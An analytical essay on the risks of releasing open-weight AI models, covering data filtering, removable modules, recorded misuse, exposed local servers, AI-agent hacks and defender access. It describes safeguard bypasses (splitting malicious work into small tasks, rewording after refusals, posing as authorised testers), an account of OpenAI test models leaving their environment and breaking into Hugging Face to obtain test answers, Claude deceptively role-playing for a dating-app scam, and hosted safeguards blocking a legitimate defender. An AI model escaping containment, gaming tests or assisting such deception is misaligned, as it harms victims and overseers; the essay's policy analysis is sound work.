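Filtering looks least promising for preventing hacking. Finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming skill, which few developers would want to remove. Later training can also add to that skill, as it did with GLM-5.3. On present evidence, a filter could make an open model noticeably safer in biology while doing little to prevent cyberattacks.

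### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering the training data also withholds knowledge from honest specialists. A virologist would get less help from a model trained without texts about viruses. A developer could train a filtered model for the public and a full one for vetted users, but at large scale that means paying for much of the work twice.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by researchers at the technology company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a way round this. Its method, GRAM, gives a model a shared core and several extra modules, each reserved for one subject. When a batch of training text is about virology, for example, the software switches on the virology module and directs what the model learns about virology into it. General text trains the core. After training, the developer can remove any module, and most of the model's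 knowledge of that subject should go with it.

The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights. The core learned from web text, computer code and scientific papers. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language. The developer can include or leave out each module, so one training run yields 16 possible combinations.

A company that wants to publish an early version could put the core on the internet and host the complete model for biologists it has vetted. It would have to delete the sensitive modules from the published files, because a local user could switch on any module that was merely inactive.

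The method could fail in a real release for several reasons. GLM-5.3 has about 940 times as many weights as the test model, and the method may separate subjects less well in a larger model that draws more connections between them. If the developer fails to recognise some dangerous text, the core may learn from it. After release, an attacker could try to train the missing subject back in, as with a filtered model. A cybersecurity module can also hold only what is specific to cybersecurity, and much of a good hacker's skill is general skill with code.

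Modular training is still more interesting for open release than another round of refusal training, because it removes the dangerous material from the weights people download instead of leaving it there and training the model not to use it.

### Models shrunk for small devices

A safeguard can fail without anyone attacking it. Developers often shrink a model so that it runs on a phone or in a car, and this can weaken its refusals of harmful requests more than its other capabilities.

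In *Layer-wise Alignment* (2025), Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, studied three models that accept pictures as well as text: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2. In these models, an image encoder passes a picture through a series of layers and sends the result to the language part. Stopping the encoder before its last layers saves time and power, but the researchers found that it also made all three models significantly more likely to give harmful answers.

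This is probably because the models had learned to refuse while receiving the encoder's normal output. The language part can still use the different output of an earlier layer, but its safety training never covered that output.

The Riverside remedy trains the model to refuse harmful requests using the output of each of several encoder layers, so that refusal no longer depends on running the full encoder. In tests on three sets of pictures and questions, this consistently reduced the harm from stopping at an earlier layer. It protects people who shorten a model for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't prevent someone from removing the refusals on purpose.

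Quantisation, the more common way to fit a language model on a home computer, keeps all the layers and seems to do less damage. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues found that models cut to four bits per weight scored about the same as the originals on tests of trustworthiness, including toxic language and privacy. Pruning, which deletes weights, did clear damage at half the weights.

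Those models were from 2024 and earlier, and a newer one may react differently, so a developer should repeat its safety tests on every compressed version it publishes. It can't do so for versions made by others, such as many of the quantised copies of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face. It can reduce the need for those copies by publishing a small, tested version of its own on the first day, before most users look for one.

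## What recorded misuse shows about hosted and local models

Records of misuse show some of what people have done with AI models, rather than what tests of safeguards show they could do. A company that hosts a model can find misuse by searching its own logs, but when a model runs on a private machine, somebody has to notice the harm first and then work out which model helped to cause it.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

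Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is. Apart from one distillation campaign, the operators used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos.

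The number of closed accounts isn't a good measure of misuse either. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), but it can ban people for breaking any of its terms, including its country restrictions. One operator can also hold many accounts. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 to produce fake political news for rural viewers.

In several of the hacking cases, Claude did much of the work itself. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic connects to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A lone French-speaking activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 European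 political and related organisations, then built a search engine for people linked to the movement the activist opposed.

Anthropic finds misuse through outside partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to an account that was writing batches of 50 political tweets for Kenya.

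Hosting helps a company catch propaganda early, because propagandists write their material on its service before publishing it. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted little visible interest. Once such material is public, Anthropic depends on other companies and public information to learn what effect it has.

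### What closing an account achieves

A ban can come long after the harm begins. Requests made with a stolen API key, the password that lets software use a customer's account, seem to the host to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks. That is a long time for hackers who, in one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

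| Operation | What the operator had done before the ban | What the ban left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Activist against European political groups | Copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases | The stolen data |
| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Built software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The finished platform, which runs on local models |
| Weapons group in northern Yemen | Developed guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | An offline simulation toolkit |
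| Platform serving virologists | Gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it | The operator's ability to return, which took days |

In the Malian case, a consultant used Claude, a hosted model, to design the surveillance platform, which runs on the user's premises with a local model. The platform can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic could stop the consultant's design work but not the surveillance. We know about this use of a local model only because the consultant also used a hosted one.

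Anthropic found the virology platform in May 2026, after one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. After the bans, the operator returned and changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm, since the same research could help develop vaccines.

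In biology, the filters seem to have achieved more than the bans. Another researcher spent weeks working with Claude on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher had to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. A filter can limit the help a user gets even when nobody has identified them, while determined users who are banned often go elsewhere.

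### What got past Claude's safeguards

Requests that looked harmless on their own were the hardest to stop. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spyware. It refused less consistently when the operator split the work into small web-development jobs.

A China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps misused Claude even more easily. Over two weeks in April 2026, it had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that it was charging customers who thought they were talking to humans. In Anthropic's sample, Claude stayed in character almost every time, even with people who disclosed a serious illness, although its reasoning occasionally identified the harm.

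A user also got past a refusal by rewording the request. Claude first refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security operation whose job was to suppress dissent, but then produced guidance that named ten private citizens to put under "control".

Anthropic's biology filters target known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so they let through other research with possible military uses. One customer of an illicit reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filter allowed the request.

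Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but they are only the ones it later discovered. Some customers had arranged for their data not to be kept, which made their misuse harder to find.

### Abuse images made with downloaded models

The evidence of serious harm from local models is strongest for AI-generated sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues found that people most often make these images with altered open image models.

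Organisations such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation work to find and remove child sexual abuse images. Their counts help show how much is circulating, but not how many offenders there are, because one person can make thousands of images and ten people can post copies of the same one. An image may also carry no trace of the model that produced it, and investigators may never see images that the maker keeps at home.

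Taking down copies limits further harm to the child but doesn't stop the next person from making more images. Policy therefore also has to rely on laws against making and possessing them, which apply to local users too. We don't have a reliable count of the people who use downloadable models to make these images, but we can be fairly confident that the models add to the harm.

### What a scan for exposed local models found

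SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, to look for local models that anyone online could reach. They searched for Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 different servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were online at any one time. Of the total, 36% were seen only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives an undated count of 10,600 exposed servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions.

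At least 201 of the 175,108 servers (about 0.11%) had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could count only the instructions that a server revealed. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reported that the researchers could read these instructions for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, which is about 1.9% of all the models. The 1.9% includes instructions that might enable harm in any way, so it doesn't conflict with the 0.11%.

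Both figures miss models whose refusals someone has removed by altering the weights, since such a model needs no special instructions. The figures also reveal little about careful criminals, who have good reason not to leave a server open to strangers. Nor do they come from a sample of private computers. By one of the survey's measures, large cloud companies hosted 32% of the servers, the same share as home and telecom networks.

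The survey found clearer evidence that criminals could use open servers than that they had done so. Anyone who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. More than 48% of the servers also advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or reaching other software, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text. But the researchers examined how people had set up the servers and didn't publish a count of attacks carried out with them.

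OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that misreports the survey as finding that criminals were exploiting thousands of open models. Anyone who used that entry to compare local and hosted misuse would be counting exposed servers as crimes.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

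In August 2026 Taiwan disclosed that hackers had used AI agents to attack its government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) dates the intrusion to 1–4 July. Most public information about it comes from the Israeli security company Dream. The hackers combined two open-source programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which let a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Their system ran up to eight agents at once.

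The agents started from one government website and mapped 21 connected systems. They guessed passwords from employee numbers, solved CAPTCHAs, and got into 85 accounts. They took more than 2,500 personnel records before moving on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Tenable found nothing new in the methods, which relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems. The agents were unusual in how quickly they worked and how many decisions they made for themselves.

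People disagree about how independently the AI agents acted in the attack on Taiwan. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes no official attribution to China. It reports that Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, considers the attack the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Blanchard and Satter (2026) report that Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. They also quote the security researcher Cris Thomas, who pointed out that a capable person still had to choose the target and set the goal. The ministry's description fits Thomas's view better than Huang's.

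The AI-agent attack on Taiwan's government systems can't be counted as an attack with a local model, because nobody had established which model the hackers used, according to АПН's *Банда ИИ-агентов взломала правительственные системы Тайваня* (2026), a short Russian news report. The agent software was open source, but such software can work with either a hosted or a downloaded model. The agents got round the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test, which suggests that the model would still refuse some requests. It could have been a hosted model or an unaltered open one.

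Taiwan's monitoring units noticed the attack and began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after it ended by Tenable's dates. Dream reconstructed the attack after recovering the agents' complete workspace. On 30 July, the security company Unit 42 exposed another hacker, who had accidentally left a similar workspace open to the internet. That hacker used Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model, but Tenable doesn't say where the model ran. Investigators can sometimes learn a great deal without a provider's logs, but in both cases they needed the attackers' own files.

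### The quiet month after GLM-5.3

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026), Nathan Lambert found little public evidence that open models were causing a wave of serious attacks, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected immediate disaster, especially since people could remove the model's safeguards cheaply. If such attacks were already common, we might expect to see more of them, because victims notice when hospitals or banks stop working, whatever model the attackers used.

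Lambert offered a possible explanation in an earlier essay about Anthropic's Mythos. As 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises it, he argued that downloading weights isn't enough to match a model's real-world performance, because an attacker also needs computing power and tools. If he is right, attackers may have found GLM-5.3 less useful than its test results suggested, or they may need longer to set it up.

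Saxe expects attackers to use open models to look for unknown software flaws "in the shadows", so the public would see little of this at first. Spies in particular try to stay unnoticed. Even the Taiwan attack, which a government detected, took almost six weeks to become public.

A month with no public reports of serious attacks using GLM-5.3 is good evidence against a large number of them, but it's compatible with a handful. Suppose each attack had a 5% chance, an invented figure, of becoming public within a month with the model correctly identified. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 60% if there had been ten attacks (0.95¹⁰) and below 1% if there had been 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰).

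The later tests of GLM-5.3 by Irregular and by Ament and colleagues make misuse more plausible, but they can't show whether criminals have done what the researchers did.

### Why the two sets of records aren't comparable

The biggest problem with comparing records of misuse is that people are much more likely to detect misuse of a hosted model than of a local one. If hosted and local models were each misused 500 times, we would expect the records to include many more of the hosted cases.

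| | Hosted models | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 500 | 500 |
| Share detected | 30% | 1% |
| Recorded cases | 150 | 5 |

The real numbers are equal, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that hosted models cause 30 times as much misuse. To recover the real numbers, we would have to divide each recorded count by its detection rate: 150 ÷ 0.30 = 500, and 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500. But nobody knows the real detection rates. Five recorded local cases would imply only 100 actual cases if investigators detected 5% of them, but 2,500 if they detected 0.2%.

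Chance makes the local estimate worse. With 500 cases and a 1% detection rate, investigators would find five on average, but in any one year they could easily find two or nine. Dividing by the correct rate would then give estimates of 200 or 900 cases. Chance would barely change the hosted estimate.

The small number of recorded local cases doesn't prove that open models are safe or that many more cases are hidden. The example shows only that equal misuse of hosted and local models could produce very different numbers of recorded cases. Local misuse could also actually be rarer, since many people who want to do harm may prefer the stronger hosted models, as Anthropic's cases suggest some do.

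Hosts and investigators also record misuse at different stages. A host may ban someone who is still planning, so its records include failed attempts. Investigators usually learn of local misuse because something has already gone wrong. Records of local misuse probably contain a larger share of completed harm, partly because nobody could interrupt it.

Some cases can't be classed simply as hosted or local. The Malian platform belongs in both categories, and the Taiwan attack can't be classified until someone identifies the model. Users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the developer of the open Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked what they believed was Kimi to analyse camera footage of someone under surveillance,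 and the request ended up in the American company's records.

The organisations that publish these records have commercial interests. Anthropic sells hosted access and benefits from showing that it can catch offenders, though its report also shows how often offenders got through. Dream, Tenable and SentinelOne sell protection against attacks. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but none of the organisations tried to collect a representative sample.

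### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would do better to start with the harm and work back to the model. They could take a random sample of cyberattacks, frauds and abuse-image cases from police forces, victims and the companies that investigate break-ins. For each case, they would record which model the offender used, where it ran and how strong the evidence was. They would need to count unknowns separately, because treating those cases as local would be as misleading as leaving them out.

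Investigators could then use the sample to estimate how much misuse hosts detect. If they found 40 attacks that used Claude, and Anthropic had already flagged 12 of them, Anthropic's detection rate for attacks of that kind would be about 30%. With a provider's permission, auditors could also create test accounts that imitate known methods of misuse and measure how long the provider takes to notice them. The tests would have to include stolen keys and work split into innocent-looking pieces, because simpler tests would make detection look better than it is.

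There is no provider's list to check for local models, but two independent sets of investigators can provide a rough substitute. Suppose the police identify 40 cases of local misuse from seized computers, private investigators identify 50 from attacks on their clients, and four cases appear on both lists. The private investigators have found four of the police's 40 cases, or 10%. If they find local cases in general at that rate, their 50 cases imply a total of about 500:

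estimated total ≈ cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both lists

The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. In practice, both groups would tend to catch careless offenders. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so researchers should treat it as a minimum.

Comparing risk also requires knowing how many people use each kind of model and how much harm each case caused. A hundred fake tweets and a stolen identity database shouldn't count equally. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one person may download a model many times, while an office may share a single copy.

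Developers deciding whether to publish a model don't know what offenders usually do after a ban, which may be the most useful information they lack. Hosting prevents harm if most offenders give up, but if most switch to a downloaded model and carry on, it mainly moves the harm to where fewer people can see it. The virology platform switched to other companies' models, but one case can't show what usually happens. To find out, providers could share anonymised records of bans with investigators, who could look for the same people, tools and targets in later attacks.

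## Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

The models that help people break into computers also help people protect them, and a record of misuse leaves out those defensive uses. If a release helps defenders more than attackers, it could reduce harm overall even though some people misuse the model.

### What the two sides claim

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. In Nvidia's copy, they add that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, as open-source software did. They also warn that attackers can breach closed models, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

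Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with the claim that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". In his reply on Anthropic's website, he called the opposite at least as likely and gave biology as the field that worries him. He wants tests before release to determine which is true. Tests can measure what a model can do, but the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly hospitals and software companies will repair their systems, which tests can't measure.

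Both sides accept that defenders need good models, but they disagree over whether defenders need the weights and whether that benefit outweighs what attackers gain from the same release. A hospital's security team could get a model as strong as the attacker's through a hosted service, so the need for comparable models supports open release only where hosted access is inadequate for defenders, as it was for Hugging Face in July 2026.

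### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how a set of AI agents stole credentials, moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets. The agents took many thousands of actions. Hugging Face's own AI flagged the intrusion by connecting suspicious signals in the company's security data.

The investigators then wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of more than 17,000 recorded events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They started with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later Hugging Face post that names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

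Hugging Face switched to Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, left the company.

Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with their refusals reduced and without the filters it applies to customers' requests. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

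Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said the incident supported "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The company was more restrained in its written account. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an attack.

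The case shows that safeguards can lock out a genuine defender in an emergency, and that an open model some months behind the best closed ones can be good enough to take over. It doesn't show that open release helps defenders more than attackers. The attacking models were closed ones with their safeguards turned down, so the incident is not evidence of how much GLM-5.2 helps criminals. Hugging Face also had the servers and staff to run a very large model. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-weight model would be enough for a company without those resources. That question matters a great deal for small early versions, and it can't be answered from this incident.

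Vetted access could have solved part of the problem. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model, when many of them faced high refusal rates. A company that already had such access in July might have finished the investigation with a hosted model. But it would have needed approval before it knew it would be attacked, and it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another firm's servers.

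Safeguards can also fail to stop attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to be carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got through by using milder wording. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. Identity checks are therefore a better way to favour defenders than stricter filters, but they work only for hosted models and only for defenders who apply.

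### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a large-scale attempt to give selected defenders a strong model (Anthropic, 2026). Its 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation were founding partners and later signed the July letter, so they evidently see no contradiction between a head start for some defenders and open models for everyone.

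Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot check most of this work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without appearing in any public count.

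Anthropic does publish figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers had patched | 629 |

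Almost seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without having an outside firm check them first, so some may be false alarms that need no patch.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is more critical. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. That figure comes from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report.

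The larger count also shows a different trend. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and 26,153 findings in September. By November, patches had risen by 49% and findings by 45%. Patches were growing slightly faster than findings but were still a small fraction of them.

Many of the findings matter less than the totals suggest. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that the maintainer had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic's security firms confirmed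 a much higher share of reviewed findings as real, 94.2%, partly because Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer doesn't consider it worth fixing.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the figure would be just as low if defenders had used a head start to repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

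### Why finding flaws is not enough

Open-source software is slow to repair mainly because volunteers do so much of the work. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October so that its members could rest. In March, AI and technology companies gave $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with the large number of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Divided among Anthropic's 5,087 reports alone, that would be about $2,460 each, and maintainers also receive reports from many other people.

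Companies that own their code fix flaws faster. Anthropic says its business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Verifying each flaw before reporting it also helps. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI scanning project that does this, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

A low rate of repair gives little protection because an attacker needs only one flaw. For example, a program might have 20 serious flaws, and an attacker with a good model might have a 10% chance of finding each one.

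| Flaws that defenders fix | Flaws left | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) |
| 2 | 18 | 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) |
| 16 | 4 | 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) |

Fixing a tenth of the flaws hardly changes the attacker's chances, while fixing four-fifths cuts those chances by more than half. Some real flaws are easier to find than others, and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same ones as attackers, which makes their repairs more valuable than the example suggests. Garrity found some sign of this overlap in 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which somebody else had probably discovered independently.

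A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers target those who haven't. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret until users have updated is less effective than it was. Ament and colleagues started from such clues when they used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox.

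In the short term, the effect of an open release on cybersecurity probably depends on who maintains the software. A company with its own security staff can run the model on private code, fix what it finds and install the fix on its own systems. An open model may well help such a company more than it helps an attacker. A volunteer with 50 unread reports gains much less from another way of finding flaws, unless the model also helps to sort the reports and write the patches. Attackers can exploit the flaws before the volunteer fixes them.

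### Why biology is different

A software company can write a patch and send it to all its customers within hours. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer, because researchers have to develop and test a vaccine or drug, manufacturers have to make enough of it, and health services have to deliver it to people who are willing to take it.

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready in under a year, but it took much longer to make and deliver enough for the world. A better model might make vaccine design much faster, but it would do less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery, so giving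 both sides the same model wouldn't help them equally.

His argument depends on models being able to help an attacker that much, and the evidence for this is incomplete. In the trial mentioned earlier, novices answered biosecurity questions far better with leading models than with internet search. But someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it, since the work takes equipment, practice and patience with failed attempts. The trial is therefore good evidence that models increase what an unskilled person knows, but much weaker evidence about whether that person could make a weapon.

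This kind of uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution in biology than in cybersecurity. One successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, and no later patch would undo it.

Open release also does less for defenders here. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, and no developer could vet them all. Far fewer people develop vaccines or track outbreaks, and most of them work for institutions that a developer can identify. A developer could give many of these researchers vetted access without publishing the model. That wouldn't help those in countries where the developer doesn't offer its models, such as the virologists who reached Claude through an illicit platform.

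A developer can make separate decisions about biology and cybersecurity. By filtering training data or using removable modules, it could restrict the most dangerous biology knowledge to vetted researchers and still publish a model that companies can run on their own machines to investigate break-ins.

### The gap as time to prepare

Supporters of delay can argue that defenders should go first without showing that open models will always favour attackers. In July 2026, AISI put the gap between closed and open models at four to seven months for cyber skills. It describes this gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to act before others have the same abilities without the same safeguards.

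*The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes its title from his name for this period. He wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. As a small demonstration, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use, to check his personal website. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. Few hospitals could let an agent change their systems so freely, because a faulty repair might interrupt care.

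Brockman expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Models may learn to write much more secure code, and their skill in mathematics may let them prove that a program is free of certain flaws, which has been too laborious for people to do widely. If he is right, the danger is greatest during the transition, while old and badly protected software is still in use. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, but he also tells readers to consider its competitors' products.

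The window can be compared with the time that repairs take. By custom, people who find a flaw keep the details private for up to 90 days or, if a patch appears before then, until about 45 days after the patch. The details of a flaw patched in two weeks can therefore be published after about 59 days. For a flaw patched just before the deadline, the wait is about 135 days, which is longer than a four-month window. Defenders also need time beforehand to find and check the flaw.

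Glasswing launched 143 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits. Shortly after the release, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in open-source software. This head start clearly produced repairs that might not otherwise have happened so soon, but when it ended, thousands of known flaws were still open, and there were many more that nobody had checked.

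Delay has costs, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to repairs that defenders wouldn't have made anyway. Several things have to happen within the window:

- **The model has to reach the people who can make repairs.** A head start for 50 large partners helps a water company only if it uses their products and installs the patches.
- **Repair has to grow along with discovery.** That means paying maintainers, checking reports before sending them and supplying a tested patch with each one.
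- **Users have to install the patches.** OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, asks for hands-on help for hospitals, water utilities and local governments that lack the staff.
- **Organisations have to protect systems they can't patch.** They can limit who has access, require a second proof of identity at login and separate old equipment from the rest of the network.

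The letter also advises organisations to use cheaper models for broad coverage and save the most capable ones for the hardest problems. The July letter made almost the same point in favour of open weights. A small published model could do much of the routine checking during the window, at a cost a local council could afford.

Uren thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems. That is a good objection to relying on permanent restrictions, but not to a delay of a few months, which is meant to give people time to do that strengthening. His objection does mean that those who ask for a delay should explain what they will finish before it ends.

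In biology, a window of four to seven months is too short for most defensive work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving the air in public buildings and preparing factories to make vaccines could protect people against an unknown virus, but they take years of spending and construction. If a model would seriously help an attacker, a short delay would make little difference, and the developer would have to keep those abilities out of the published weights until such defences exist.

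Before releasing an early model, a developer could run it on important software that stronger models have already scanned. If it finds few serious flaws, defenders have probably fixed most of the ones it can detect, and releasing it would give more defenders a private tool at little extra risk to that software. If it finds many, the developer should report them and wait for the patches before publishing the weights.

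## What oversight remains after release

A developer that later regrets publishing a model's weights has to rely on others to limit the damage. Download sites, hosting companies, cloud providers, employers and banks can still stop some kinds of misuse, but most can do little about a copy already running on a private machine.

### Download platforms and hosting companies

Most people get open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face. These platforms can delete a model, require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading it, or reject copies altered to remove the refusals. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model could work because anyone who wanted the model would have to get it from a platform or run it on servers owned by a company such as Amazon or Google, and US law can reach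 both. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, expects a banned model to go underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't look for it.

He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only the people who obey it. The objection gets stronger the longer a model has been out. At the download rate Casper and colleagues reported for the larger gpt-oss, a platform that deleted a model after a week would already have served about 700,000 copies.

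Small models are also easier to share. Over a 100-megabit connection, a compressed Muse Glimmer (15 gigabytes) takes 20 minutes to send, while Kimi K3 (1,400 gigabytes) takes about 31 hours. A takedown might seriously slow the spread of Kimi K3, but it would do much less to slow the spread of Glimmer, which fits on a cheap memory stick. It would have no effect on a copy on a machine that never goes online again.

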